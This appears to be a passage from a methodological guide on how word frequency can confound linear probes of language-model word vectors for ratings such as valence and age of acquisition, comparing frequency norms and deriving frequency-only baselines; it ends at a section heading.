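However, a better predictor of reading times is not always a cleaner measure of frequency. The *Guide* includes many texts for children, and age of acquisition correlates with its first-grade counts at −.68 but with its college counts at only −.17. Controlling for the *Guide*'s total count may therefore remove some of the effect of early learning. Zevin and Seidenberg consider this possibility but prefer to explain their results by how often a person has met a word over a lifetime. *The influence of age of acquisition in word reading and other tasks*, a reply to their paper, reports that in French the effect of early learning on reading aloud remained after controlling for frequency in both child and adult texts.

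### Human exposure and training data

All these tests compare frequency measures with human behaviour. In a probing study, word frequency can affect both the ratings, which come from people who have heard and read words in daily life, and the vectors, which come from a model trained on a particular collection of text. SUBTLEX-US is a good estimate of how often people meet a word, but it was not designed to estimate how often the word appears in the model's training text.

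If a probe exploits frequency information that the model picked up in training, the relevant frequencies are those in the training corpus, and SUBTLEX-US can stand in for them only as far as the two agree. Brysbaert and New show where the two are likely to differ. They predicted each one-syllable word's contextual diversity in SUBTLEX-US from its frequency in HAL, then listed the words with the largest errors. The predictions were too high for *node*, *web*, *text* and *width*, and too low for *dad*, *bye*, *hush* and *kid*. A model trained mostly on web text probably has a similar imbalance.

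Such differences may also correlate with the features that researchers probe for. Technical words are likely to be less emotional than words for family life. A researcher who controls only for subtitle frequency will underestimate how common *node* was in the model's training data and overestimate how common *dad* was, so a probe for emotion may score higher by picking up the remaining difference in frequency.

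How often people encounter a word still matters even when training counts are available, because ratings may depend on how well the raters know the word. A word's vector also reflects the kinds of text the word occurs in, so it may carry information about everyday use that the training count does not. For instance, if a word appears mostly in dialogue, a probe might detect from its vector that people say it often.

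People differ in their exposure to words. *Investigating Lexical Change through Cross-Linguistic Colexification Patterns* (2025), which uses SUBTLEX for three languages, notes that the reading experiments behind these norms often tested university students and that other corpora might suit other groups better. Brysbaert and colleagues report that book-based counts sometimes work better for older people. These differences matter if a wide range of adults supplied the ratings.

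### How the alternatives compare

*Beyond Film Subtitles* (Nohejl, Hudi and colleagues, 2024) compares many frequency measures on the same data. The table gives their correlations with lexical decision times and familiarity ratings for English. TUBELEX is the paper's own set of norms, from 171 million words of YouTube subtitles.

| Measure | Source of the text | Lexical decision time | Familiarity |
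|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSubtitles | film and television subtitles | −.647 | .776 |
| SubIMDB | subtitles of family, comedy and children's titles | −.646 | .781 |
| SUBTLEX-US | American film and television subtitles | −.633 | .773 |
| wordfreq | seven kinds of text | −.632 | .771 |
| TUBELEX | YouTube subtitles | −.627 | .777 |
| British National Corpus, spoken part | transcribed speech | −.548 | .741 |
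| Wikipedia | encyclopedia articles | −.540 | .661 |

The first five are so similar that the choice between them matters little for estimating human exposure. Wikipedia does clearly worse, although training corpora commonly include encyclopedia text. The text that models learn from can therefore be a poor guide to what people know, which is a reason to distinguish a word's frequency in training data from its frequency in human experience.

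The choice of measure also affects how strongly frequency correlates with rated features. *Collecting and Exploring Everyday Language for Predicting Psycholinguistic Properties of Words* (Paetzold and Specia, 2016) correlated several measures with older norms for 3,503 to 9,392 words, depending on the feature.

| Frequency from | Age of acquisition | Familiarity | Concreteness |
|---|---|---|---|
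| Kučera and Francis | −.447 | .669 | −.180 |
| Wikipedia | −.412 | .676 | −.043 |
| HAL | −.511 | .732 | −.064 |
| SUBTLEX-US | −.676 | .774 | .017 |
| SubIMDB | −.698 | .781 | .037 |
| SubIMDB, family films only | −.746 | .742 | .043 |

Frequency in Wikipedia accounts for 17% of the variation in age of acquisition, and frequency in SUBTLEX-US accounts for 46%. A researcher could therefore conclude that frequency explains a modest or a large part of a probe's success, depending only on which frequency norms they used. The correlation between frequency and concreteness even changes sign between the two. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues reported a correlation of .158 between concreteness and SUBTLEX-US frequency using a much larger set of concreteness norms, so the choice of words matters too.

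#### SubIMDB

The last two rows come from SubIMDB, which Paetzold and Specia built from 38,102 subtitle files containing about 225 million words. They chose only family, comedy and children's titles because they expected these to use more accessible language than other films. Its word frequencies predict reading times slightly better than those from SUBTLEX-US.

SubIMDB's selection of genres is a drawback for research on emotion. Paetzold and Specia found that words such as *abortion*, *rapist* and *overdose* were unusually rare in children's films compared with a general subtitle collection. Unpleasant words may therefore look rarer in SubIMDB than they are in everyday life, which would exaggerate the link between valence and frequency. The strong correlation between word frequency in family films and age of acquisition also needs caution, since these films partly reflect which words adults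 think children know.

#### wordfreq

*wordfreq*, a software library by Robyn Speer, draws on a more varied mixture of sources. It covers more than 40 languages, and its English frequencies combine Wikipedia, subtitles, news, books, web pages, Twitter and Reddit. To limit the influence of unusual sources, Speer dropped the highest and lowest frequency for each word and averaged the rest. Since the mixture includes web pages and Wikipedia, it probably resembles a model's training data more closely than subtitles do.

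The subtitle component of wordfreq includes SUBTLEX, so close agreement between the two measures would partly reflect shared data. The larger English list in wordfreq stops at a Zipf value of 1, but the library returns 0 for words not on it, which creates an artificial gap of a full unit unless the user sets a higher minimum. For unlisted compounds, the library instead estimates a value, which can be far too high. For example, it gives *owl-flavored* a value of 3.3, higher than the SUBTLEX-US value for *measly*.

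The wordfreq data end in about 2021. Speer explains in *Why wordfreq will not be updated* that text generated by language models now fills much of the web and distorts word counts. For example, ChatGPT used *delve* so heavily that the word's overall frequency rose about tenfold. Twitter and Reddit have also stopped providing the free data the library relied on, and Speer no longer wants to do work that could benefit generative AI.

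The cut-off in wordfreq keeps most machine-generated text out of the counts, which is partly an advantage for estimating human exposure. It is a weakness for studying a recent model, because if the training data include text written by other models, a word such as *delve* may have been far more common there than in wordfreq.

#### Counts from training corpora

The most direct solution is to count words in the training data. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) presents a search tool that makes this practical for several open corpora, including Dolma (3 trillion tokens), RedPajama (1.4 trillion), the Pile (380 billion) and C4 (200 billion). Anyone can query them through a public website.

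To avoid reading through a trillion tokens for every word, the tool uses a *suffix array*, a list of all the positions in the corpus, sorted by the text that begins at each one. This puts all occurrences of a word next to one another in the list, like dictionary entries that start with the same letters. The tool then only has to find the first and last occurrences to get the count, which takes less than 20 milliseconds on average in RedPajama.

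In corpora this large, chance has little effect on the counts. A word that occurs once in every 100 million words would appear about 30,000 times in Dolma, but might not appear in SUBTLEX-US. However, the tool searches for sequences of tokens, so capitalised and lowercase forms may need separate queries, and when a rare word consists of several tokens, the same sequence can match the beginning of a longer word.

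Training counts are fully appropriate only if they come from the corpus the model was trained on. Researchers can get these counts for a few open models. For example, EleutherAI trained its Pythia models on the Pile, and the Allen Institute for AI trained its first OLMo models on Dolma. Most companies do not publish their training data, so a study of Llama 3.1 or Claude has to use an open corpus as an approximation. That corpus is probably closer to the model's training data than film subtitles are, but nobody outside the company can check how close.

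The comparisons by Nohejl and colleagues and by Paetzold and Specia relate each measure to human data, so they don't show how closely SUBTLEX-US matches a training corpus. Researchers can check this in a few minutes by correlating the log counts from SUBTLEX-US with those from the training corpus for the words in their study. The correlation is worth reporting because it will differ between a list of everyday words and a list that includes technical terms.

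### Which measure to use, and when to use two

The choice of measure depends on which alternative explanation the researcher wants to rule out. If ratings might partly reflect how well people know the words, a measure of human exposure is appropriate. For American English, that means SUBTLEX-US, preferably its contextual diversity version. If the probe might be using the model's frequency information, the researcher needs word counts from the training data, or from a similar open corpus when the training data are secret. When neither is practical, wordfreq is a reasonable compromise.

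Both worries apply to most probing studies, so it is usually safest to regress on log subtitle frequency and log training frequency together. This removes whatever either measure can predict linearly. The two will be strongly correlated, so their separate weights will be hard to interpret, but this matters little when the aim is only to remove their joint effect. Brysbaert and colleagues report that combinations of sources generally predict human reading times better than single sources.

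A second frequency measure is unnecessary if it correlates almost perfectly with the first. If adding it noticeably changes a probe's result, the first measure was an incomplete control. An imperfect measure always leaves some of the effect of frequency uncontrolled, and two imperfect measures together will usually leave less than one. Researchers should also choose their measures before running the probe, because the differences in age of acquisition above are large enough that a convenient choice of measure could change the conclusion.

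### Other properties to control for

Frequency is related to several other word properties, some of which may affect a model's vectors directly. Brysbaert and colleagues name word length, age of acquisition and similarity to other words as the main ones. In reading experiments, frequency typically explains 30–40% of the variation in performance, but only 5–10% after researchers control for these other properties, so much of the apparent frequency effect is shared with them.

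Word length is easy to control and could plausibly affect the vectors, because language models tend to split long, rare words into several tokens. A probe could detect the split and use it as a clue to the word's rarity, so the number of tokens is worth including alongside the number of letters.

*Spelling neighbours* are words that differ from a given word by one letter, as *cat* and *cot* do. In a set of 528 words, Zevin and Seidenberg found that the number of neighbours correlated with word length at −.714 and with frequency at only .142. Short words have many more neighbours, so controlling for neighbours adds less when a study already controls for length.

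Part of speech is related to frequency and may also be related to valence or concreteness. The SUBTLEX-US list now includes parts of speech from an automatic tagger, but rare words need checking by hand. For example, the tagger labels *horsefly* as an adverb, apparently because it ends in *-ly*.

*Semantic diversity* reflects how much the documents containing a word differ in subject, which contextual diversity does not. Two words may occur in the same number of documents, but one may appear only in documents about cooking and the other in documents on many subjects. Brysbaert and colleagues describe experiments in which people learned new words from texts and later recognised them faster and more accurately if the texts had covered different subjects. Because language models build vectors from context, differences in semantic diversity could affect the vectors even of equally frequent words.

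*Word prevalence*, the percentage of people who know a word, comes from people rather than a corpus. It is useful for words such as *ladle* and *hinge*, which are familiar but seldom mentioned. In a large Dutch study, it explained about 7% of the variation in response times beyond what all the other known variables explained. A probing study could use it to separate words that raters barely know from words that are merely uncommon in text.

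None of these properties belongs in every analysis, because controlling for one, such as age of acquisition, can remove part of the feature under study. Controlling for length or number of tokens is less likely to do this, because they describe a word's written form rather than its meaning.

### Versions for other languages

SUBTLEX norms exist for several other languages, including Dutch, Spanish, German and Chinese, and the subtitle method began with French. Van Heuven and colleagues compiled a separate version for British English from 45,099 BBC broadcasts with 201.7 million words, because American counts are misleading for words that have a different spelling (*labour*) or meaning (*biscuits*, *pants*) in British English.

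Outside English, many subtitles are translations. Nohejl and colleagues point out that more than 92% of the Spanish corpus comes from English-language originals and less than 3% is originally Spanish. In Vietnamese, subtitles predicted reading times no better than written text did. To avoid translated subtitles, Nohejl and colleagues based their norms only on YouTube videos with speech and subtitles in the same language, although for Chinese they also had to accept videos with no language label on the audio. In Spanish, their norms correlate with lexical decision times at −.811, compared with −.763 for SUBTLEX. The two are about equal in Chinese (−.575 and −.587).

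The YouTube norms also cover Japanese and Indonesian, which had no SUBTLEX version. In Japanese, they correlate with familiarity ratings at .624, while frequencies from a general collection of film subtitles correlate at only .314. Lemma counts are more useful in some of these languages than in English. Spanish verbs have dozens of forms, and adding the counts for those forms together strengthened the correlation with how difficult readers find a word from −.604 to −.650.

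## Testing whether the model's vectors carry frequency

Frequency can inflate a probe's score only if the model's vectors contain information about it. To check this, a researcher can train a second probe on the same vectors to predict log frequency instead of valence or concreteness. Evidence from static word vectors, BERT and recent language models suggests that such a probe will usually succeed, although models differ in how they encode frequency.

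### The frequency probe

The frequency probe uses the same words, layer, vectors, and split into training and held-out words as the original probe, but its target is log frequency. The researcher fits a ridge regression and calculates R² on the held-out words. If R² is close to zero, a linear probe for valence can't be relying on log frequency, even if valence and log frequency are strongly correlated. A high R² shows that the valence probe could be relying on log frequency, but not that it is.

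Tikhomirova and Wulff tested this by fitting the same kind of probe to word frequency as to the ratings. Ten of their word properties were log frequencies from different corpora, including SUBTLEX-US. The advantage of vectors taken in context held for frequency too, so placing words in sentences makes frequency easier to recover.

The probe must be tested on words that were not in its training data, not just on new sentences containing the training words. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear classifier can identify the input token very accurately from a model's earliest layers. A probe fitted to *banquet* in one sentence could therefore identify the word in another and return the right frequency, even if the vectors did not encode frequency in any general way.

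Counts from the training data are again the best choice. If the data are secret, token numbers are a rough substitute, since tokenizers tend to give lower numbers to more common pieces of text. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) found a Spearman correlation of −.725 between a token's number in GPT-2 and its frequency in nine billion tokens of web text.

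Three simpler checks show where the frequency information lies:

- **Length.** A vector's length, or norm, is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The researcher correlates it with log frequency.
- **Leading principal components.** These are the directions along which the vectors vary most. The researcher correlates each word's position along the first few with log frequency.
- **Nearest neighbours.** The researcher finds the words with the most similar vectors to a given word and checks whether they are about equally common. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which ignores their lengths.

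The leading components are especially important because ridge regression penalizes large weights. If words differ greatly along a direction, a small weight on it is enough to change the predictions, so a ridge probe uses it more readily than a direction with little variation. When the first component tracks frequency, a valence probe can pick up frequency with only a small weight.

Length is harder for a linear probe to use, because the probe only computes a weighted sum of a vector's entries, which doesn't give its length. But if all the vectors point partly in the same direction, longer vectors also extend further in that direction, and the probe can detect that.

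### How frequency enters the vectors

A model's vectors usually start as small random numbers. A word's input vector changes mainly when the word appears in the training text, so common words receive far more updates. *FRAGE* (2018) reports that the vectors of common words moved on average twice as far during training as those of rare words, which stayed near the origin. The nearest neighbours of a rare word were usually other rare words with unrelated meanings.

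The output side of a language model has a more direct reason to encode frequency. To predict the next token, the model multiplies its final vector h by an output table, the *unembedding matrix*, which contains one vector uᵢ for each token. This gives every token a score, called a logit, which the model then converts into a probability. When the preceding text offers no clue, the best prediction is each token's overall frequency pᵢ. To make that prediction, the model needs

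uᵢ · h = log pᵢ + c

where uᵢ · h multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors and adds up the results, and c is the same for every token. This equation has the same form as a linear probe, with h as the weights and log frequency as the target. The better a model meets this requirement, the better a linear frequency probe will work on its output table. *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings* (2026) uses the relationship in reverse, working out an "average" final vector for Qwen, Mistral and Llama models from their output tables and estimated word frequencies.

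Some models use a single table for both input and output (weight tying), so the same requirement applies to their input vectors. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) compared tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B early in training, after 20 billion tokens. Vector length varied with frequency in much the same way in the tied table and the untied output table, while the untied input vectors had barely changed from their starting values.

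#### Words split into several tokens

Tokenisation can also reveal that a word is rare. BERT's vocabulary contains about 30,000 tokens, mostly words that occur more than about 10,000 times in its training data. BERT splits rarer words into pieces, so *intermission* becomes *inter* and *mission*. Many researchers average the pieces' vectors, which gives a shorter vector if they point in different directions. For example, the average of two equally long vectors at right angles is only 71% as long as either of them. Averages also tend to lie closer to the centre of all the vectors, and a probe could learn to associate both features with rarity. But *inter* is itself a common token, so the average may also contain misleading information about the frequency of *intermission*.

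Using only the vector for a split word's first piece does not remove the difference between split and whole words. In *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) used this method with BERT, then trained classifiers to identify which of 1,000 words a vector came from. The classifiers misidentified 4% of the examples of split words and 17% of the examples of whole words. The vector for *inter* must therefore contain enough information about the following token to distinguish *intermission* from *interwar*. The higher error rate for whole words probably reflects their frequency, since the rate was 40% for words with more than ten million occurrences and 3% for words with between 100 and 1,000.

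A researcher can estimate how much tokenisation contributes by repeating the frequency probe on single-token words only. However, leaving out split words also removes much of the low end of the frequency range, which can lower R² by itself, so a lower R² is not conclusive.

### Static vectors

In an early frequency probe from 2015, Schnabel and colleagues tested six kinds of static vectors built from the same text. They scaled the vectors to the same length, then trained a classifier to separate common words from rare ones, with the boundary set anywhere from 100 to 50,000 occurrences. The classifier beat chance with every kind of vector and was almost perfect with GloVe for boundaries up to 1,000. CBOW, a version of the word2vec method, encoded a very different amount of frequency information from GloVe, although these two did best on tests of word meaning. The amount of frequency information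 therefore depends partly on the training method, not only on how language works.

Schnabel and colleagues also looked at the 1,000 nearest neighbours of words from a standard similarity test and found that a neighbour's frequency was related to its rank. *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks* (Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2016) takes this to mean that words of similar frequency lie closer together than their meanings warrant. But many of the test words, such as *money* and *love*, are common, so the result might instead arise because common words are close to all words. *FRAGE* reports that rare words have rare neighbours, which fits the interpretation of Faruqui and colleagues better.

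Common and rare words also differ in meaning and use, so none of this shows that frequency itself changes a vector. Wilson and Schakel (2015), in *Controlled Experiments for Word Embeddings*, separated frequency from meaning and use by editing the training text, 482 million words of Wikipedia. For example, they replaced each occurrence of *squad* with an invented *pseudoword*, chosen at random so that about half of the occurrences became SQUAD_1, a quarter SQUAD_2, an eighth SQUAD_3, and so on. The pseudowords therefore appeared in the same kinds of context, but each was about half as common as the one before. Wilson and Schakel did this for eight randomly chosen words and for *the*, which was common enough to yield 18 pseudowords, and then trained CBOW vectors on the edited text.

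Both the direction and the length of the vectors changed with frequency. Two pseudowords from the same series tended to have lower cosine similarity the further apart they were in frequency. Length increased roughly linearly with frequency, at a different rate for each word. Because direction changed too, scaling all the vectors to the same length would not have removed the frequency information.

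A vector's length also depends on how distinctive the word's contexts are, so length alone is an unreliable measure of frequency. Wilson and Schakel also made equally common pseudowords and scattered a different share of each one's occurrences at random through the text. The larger this share, the shorter the vector. When they scattered a meaningless word entirely at random, its vectors were about the same length at every frequency. This suggests that extra updates lengthen a vector only if they consistently push it in the same direction.

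The experiment is strong evidence that frequency affects the vectors, because the pseudowords in a series differ only in frequency. But it covers only one method, with vectors of only 100 numbers. Repeating it with a large language model would require retraining the model on edited text, which is far more expensive.

### BERT

BERT gives a word a different vector in each context. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) measured how spread out these vectors were for each of 39,621 words. They took ten Wikipedia sentences for each word and calculated the radius of the smallest sphere that contained all ten vectors. The radius correlated with log frequency at .62, so the vectors of common words tended to be more spread out.

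Common words also tend to have more senses, which could explain the spread. In a smaller set of words, frequency alone explained 48% of the variation in radius, the number of senses alone explained 45%, and the two together explained 58%. Most of the explained variation is shared between the two, but frequency accounts for 10 to 15 percentage points that the number of senses does not.

A probe usually receives one vector per word, but the spread of a word's vectors across sentences can still affect it. If an experimenter averages those vectors, the ones that point in different directions partly cancel out, so a wider spread shortens the average. Zhou and colleagues also found that frequency was related to the average length of the individual vectors. This may strengthen or offset the shortening, and an experimenter can only find out which by checking directly.

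The wider spread also distorts cosine similarity. Zhou and colleagues used pairs of sentences that contain the same word, with either the same meaning ("avoid the company of gamblers" and "avoided the ball") or different meanings. They found that cosine similarity fell as the word's frequency rose, even among pairs with the same meaning and after controlling for the number of senses, part of speech and whether the word had the same form in both sentences. They then counted pairs with a similarity above .8 as having the same meaning. For the most common words, only 25% of pairs passed this cut-off, although human judges had assigned the same meaning to 54%.

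A partial explanation is geometric. Seen from the origin, a sphere of radius r whose centre is at distance d spans an angle of 2 arcsin(r/d). A larger sphere at the same distance spans a wider angle, so more of its points can lie far from the direction of a comparison word. Zhou and colleagues worked this out in two dimensions and note that the argument does not explain why common words are less similar to themselves across contexts.

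A linear correction for frequency did little to improve predictions of human similarity ratings from cosine similarity, raising the explained variation only from 44.3% to 44.6%. This is a warning for studies that measure a word's pleasantness by its cosine similarity to a reference vector, because frequency can affect their results even without a fitted probe.

Later models of the same general type may behave differently. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) found only a weak relationship between token frequency and the stability of the vectors during training in two EuroBERT models, with average correlations of about −.2 and .1. Stability during training differs from spread across sentences, but the result is a reason to test each model rather than assume it resembles BERT.

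### Recent language models

Newer research has identified parts of language models that deal with frequency directly. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied individual neurons, the units inside a model's layers, in Pythia 410M. They counted tokens in its training corpus, the Pile, and defined a frequency direction among the logits:

vᵢ = log pᵢ − average of log p over all tokens

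Moving the logits along the frequency direction makes common tokens more likely and rare ones less likely. Stolfo and colleagues fixed one neuron at a time at its average activity and measured the change in the model's prediction error. They then repeated the measurement while holding the logits constant along the frequency direction. The change in error was much smaller for some neurons, so these neurons affect predictions largely by raising or lowering tokens according to their frequency. They found similar neurons in GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B.

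Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, found a related mechanism in larger models. They looked for *outlier dimensions*, positions in the final-layer vector that hold extreme values for at least half of all inputs. Pythia-12B has 36 among its 5,120 dimensions. Setting these to zero reduced the model's next-token accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3% and increased the number of different tokens it predicted from 7,504 to 11,116. When they kept only the outlier dimensions, the model predicted 195 different tokens, most often *the*.

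Five of the eight models showed this pattern, including versions of Llama, Mistral, Qwen and OLMo. In OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, removing the outlier dimensions made almost no difference to accuracy. In the third exception, Stable LM 12B, removing them reduced accuracy but also reduced the variety of predictions.

Word frequency is apparently among the first things a language model learns. At training step 500, Pythia-12B was already predicting words such as *the* and *and* too often. Its outlier dimensions became numerous only after about 3,000 steps, so it had learned to favour common tokens by some other means.

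However, these mechanisms concern the token that the model is about to predict. The final-layer vector for *banquet* is used to predict the next word, so its frequency information need not reflect how common *banquet* itself is. Macocco and colleagues also found that the outlier dimensions act much like a constant, favouring common tokens whatever the context. A probe can't use values that barely change from word to word to tell words apart. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that common tokens also dominate the predictions that researchers can read from early and middle layers, but those predictions also concern the next token rather than the current one.

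Evidence about the input word matters more for probing. Macocco and colleagues cite 2022 research on BERT which found that extreme dimensions in the hidden layers had larger values for more common input tokens, though this relationship weakened in later layers. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) reports a Spearman correlation of −.63 between a token's count and the variance of the numbers in its input vector. The vectors still carried information about the count after layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales each vector and here made their lengths equal.

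Frequency does not affect length in the same way in every model, or even in both tables of one model:

| Vectors | How length relates to frequency | Source |
|---|---|---|
| CBOW word vectors | longer for common words | Wilson and Schakel |
| OLMo-1B input table, untied, early in training | nearly all lengths between 0.8 and 1.0 | *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* |
| OLMo-1B output table, early in training | rises up to about 10,000 occurrences, then falls | *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* |
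| GPT-2 output table | many of the longest vectors belong to rare tokens | *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* |

The GPT-2 result includes "glitch tokens", which are so rare that the model barely learned them. The curve for the OLMo output table rises and then falls, so a plot is more informative than a correlation coefficient, which could be near zero even though vector length and log frequency are clearly related.

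### Training frequency and linear representations of facts

Frequency may also affect how well a model represents other information. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied facts such as "Miles Davis plays the trumpet". For each type of fact, they tested whether a single linear formula could convert the model's vector for the subject (*Miles Davis*) into its vector for the object (*trumpet*):

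o ≈ Ws + b

Here, s is the subject's vector at a middle layer, o is the final vector from which the model predicts the object, and W and b are the same for every fact of that type. They estimated W and b from eight examples. They tested the formula by using it to edit the subject's vector and counting how often the model switched to the intended new object, for example from *trumpet* to *guitar*.

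These edits succeeded more often for types of fact whose subjects and objects occurred together more often in the training data (a correlation of .82). They almost always succeeded once the average pair had occurred together about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J or 4,000 for OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, this held even early in training if the pairs had already occurred together often enough.

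Merullo and colleagues also estimated training frequencies from how well the formulas worked. They fitted a regression on OLMo-7B and applied it to GPT-J, which was trained on different data. Its estimates of how often an object occurred were within a factor of ten of the true count 65% of the time, compared with 31% for guessing the average. Individual estimates could be far off. *Princess Diana* occurs 27,094 times in GPT-J's training data, but the regression estimated 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry.

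These results do not show that a valence probe detects frequency. Merullo and colleagues studied only factual relations and left other kinds for future work. Their main measure was how often two terms occur together, which has no obvious counterpart for valence, a property of a single word. If single words had a similar threshold, most rated words would probably exceed it, since even rare words occur many thousands of times in a training corpus of trillions of tokens.

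The results suggest that a probe may be more accurate for common words because the model has learned them better. Such a probe would still be reading valence, though less reliably for rare words, rather than using frequency as a clue to it. A researcher can look for this by comparing the probe's errors on common and rare words, while allowing that human ratings of rare words may also be less reliable.

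## Computing what frequency alone would predict

The correlation between a rating and log frequency limits how much frequency information can help to predict that rating. If the relationship is linear, frequency can account for at most about 3% of the variation in valence ratings and about 35% of the variation in age of acquisition. Researchers can calculate these limits from the ratings and word counts alone, before they probe any model. A frequency probe shows only whether a model's vectors contain frequency information, so it can't replace this calculation.

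### The limit on a frequency-only probe

Let p be the probe's prediction for a word, f the word's log frequency and y its rating, all rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A regression of the rating on log frequency splits each rating into two parts:

y = r(f, y) × f + e

Here r(f, y) is the correlation between log frequency and the rating, and e is whatever log frequency does not predict. For variables on this scale, a correlation is simply the average product of the two values, so multiplying both sides by p and averaging over words gives

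r(p, y) = r(p, f) × r(f, y) + average of (p × e)

If the probe's predictions are related to the ratings only through log frequency, and only linearly, p is unrelated to e and the last term is zero. This leaves

r(p, y) = r(p, f) × r(f, y)

No correlation is larger than 1, so the probe's correlation with the ratings can't be larger than r(f, y), and its R² can't be larger than the square of r(f, y). For valence, r(f, y) is the .182 reported earlier, which limits R² to .033. The regression from GloVe vectors to valence reached a correlation of .73, four times the limit of .182, so something other than a linear effect of frequency must account for most of its success.

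A score above the limit shows that the probe uses something besides frequency, but a score below it is ambiguous, because a probe that detects valence weakly might also reach only .15. The researcher can tighten the limit by correlating the probe's predictions with log frequency. If that correlation is .40, frequency contributes .40 × .182, or about .07, to the score. Some correlation with frequency is normal, since even a perfect valence probe would correlate with log frequency at .182.

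The formula applies to any number computed from a model. In *From Exposure to Expectation*, Portillo López (2026) used *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model gives a word in its context, to predict when children learn 225 Spanish nouns. The study computed surprisal with three models, both in a fixed sentence and in real speech to children. Frequency in speech to children correlated with age of acquisition at −.59. Multiplying −.59 by a surprisal measure's correlation with frequency gives the correlation we would expect between that measure and age of acquisition if frequency were the only link.

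| Surprisal measure | Correlation with frequency | Expected correlation with age of acquisition | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTIN, fixed sentence | −.30 | .18 | .18 |
| mGPT, fixed sentence | −.28 | .17 | .29 |
| BETO, fixed sentence | −.38 | .22 | .31 |
| BERTIN, real speech | −.24 | .14 | .14 |
| BETO, real speech | −.24 | .14 | .17 |
| mGPT, real speech | −.20 | .12 | .16 |

These are Spearman correlations, for which the formula is only approximate. Frequency accounts for all of the BERTIN results and for more than half of each of the others. The largest excess over the frequency prediction is for mGPT in the fixed sentence. This was also the only measure that still had a detectable link to age of acquisition in a rank-based analysis controlling for frequency and word length, but the link was no longer detectable after correcting for testing six measures.

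A valence result from brain data has the same problem. Andric (2025), in *Brain-Grounded Axes for Reading and Steering LLM States*, derived 20 axes from brain recordings of people listening to stories in Chinese. One axis correlated with valence at .114, and a permutation test gave p = .001. But it also correlated with log frequency at .51, so a correlation of .22 between frequency and valence among these words would produce the whole effect. That is close to the English value of .18. Andric treats the valence result as secondary for this reason.

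### Why a small correlation can still matter

An R² of .033 sounds negligible, but frequency matters more when a study compares only the most pleasant words with the least pleasant. Suppose that a researcher takes the top and bottom tenths of words by valence and trains a classifier to tell them apart. If valence and log frequency follow a normal distribution together, the accuracy of a classifier that uses only frequency follows in four steps:

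1. The top tenth of a normal distribution starts 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, and its members average 1.755 standard deviations above it.
2. The average log frequency of these words is therefore .182 × 1.755 = .32 standard deviations above the mean. The bottom tenth is .32 below.
3. Selecting words by valence barely narrows the spread of log frequency within each group, which is still .99 standard deviations.
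4. The best cut-off is halfway between the groups. The share of words on the correct side is Φ(.32 / .99) ≈ .63, where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x.

The classifier is right about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Log frequency now explains about 9.5% of the variation in the labels, almost three times its share in the full set of words. The table gives the same calculation for other features and less extreme groups, using the correlations reported earlier.

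| Rated feature | Correlation with log frequency | Highest R² | Accuracy: top and bottom halves | Quarters | Tenths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age of acquisition | −.592 | .35 | 70% | 81% | 89% |
| Valence | .182 | .033 | 56% | 59% | 63% |
| Dominance | .167 | .028 | 55% | 58% | 62% |
| Concreteness | .158 | .025 | 55% | 58% | 61% |
| Arousal | −.033 | .001 | 51% | 52% | 52% |

Statistical significance does not rule out a frequency confound. A tenth of the words in the main valence norms is about 1,376 words. With two groups of that size, an accuracy of 63% is 13 standard errors above chance, even though the classifier has no information about meaning.

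Extremely negative words are more common than the assumed straight-line relationship predicts, so the true figure for valence is probably below 63%. The choice of words can also raise the figure. In the smaller English emotion norms that Garcia and colleagues used, valence correlates with log frequency at .368, and the same calculation gives 75% for the extreme tenths. Training the frequency-only classifier on the words in the study is therefore safer than relying on the table.

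### Fitting the baselines

The limit assumes a straight line and a single confound. A *frequency-only baseline* avoids the first assumption by predicting the rating from frequency directly, with a curve if necessary. The procedure is as follows:

1. Divide the words into training and test folds once, and use the same folds for every model below.
2. Predict the rating from log frequency alone. Add a squared term or a spline (a smooth curve made of short pieces) so that the prediction can bend.
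3. Add the other covariates, such as a second frequency measure, word length, number of tokens and part of speech.
4. Fit the ordinary probe, which uses the vectors alone.
5. Fit a probe that uses the covariates and the vectors together.
6. Report all four held-out scores and the gain from adding the vectors:

ΔR² = R²(covariates and vectors) − R²(covariates)

A curved relationship between frequency and the ratings matters even though the probe is linear. The probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector, and some of those numbers may rise and then fall with frequency. If a curve predicts the ratings better than a straight line does, a probe could match the curve's accuracy from frequency alone, so the limit rises to the correlation between the ratings and the best curve's predictions.

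Portillo López used the same kind of comparison. Log frequency and word length together explained 37.5% of the variation in age of acquisition. Adding a surprisal measure raised this by 0 to 1.1 percentage points, and no gain was reliable after correction. The analysis added only one predictor at a time, so it did not need held-out words. A probing study has to measure the gain on held-out words because a vector adds thousands of predictors at once.

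Frequency-only baselines are often hard to beat when the target is closely tied to frequency. *UOL@IDEM at BEA 2026 Shared Task 1* (2026) describes models that predict how difficult words are for learners with different first languages. For Spanish speakers, a frequency-only model had a slightly smaller typical error on the development data (1.086) than a model with all the features (1.095). The full model did better on the final test data, so differences this small are unreliable. *To Words and Beyond* (2026) compares language models' predictions with human reading times. Its baselines include a regression on word length, frequency and surprisal, and regressions on BERT and GloVe vectors.

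#### Joint gain and simple subtraction

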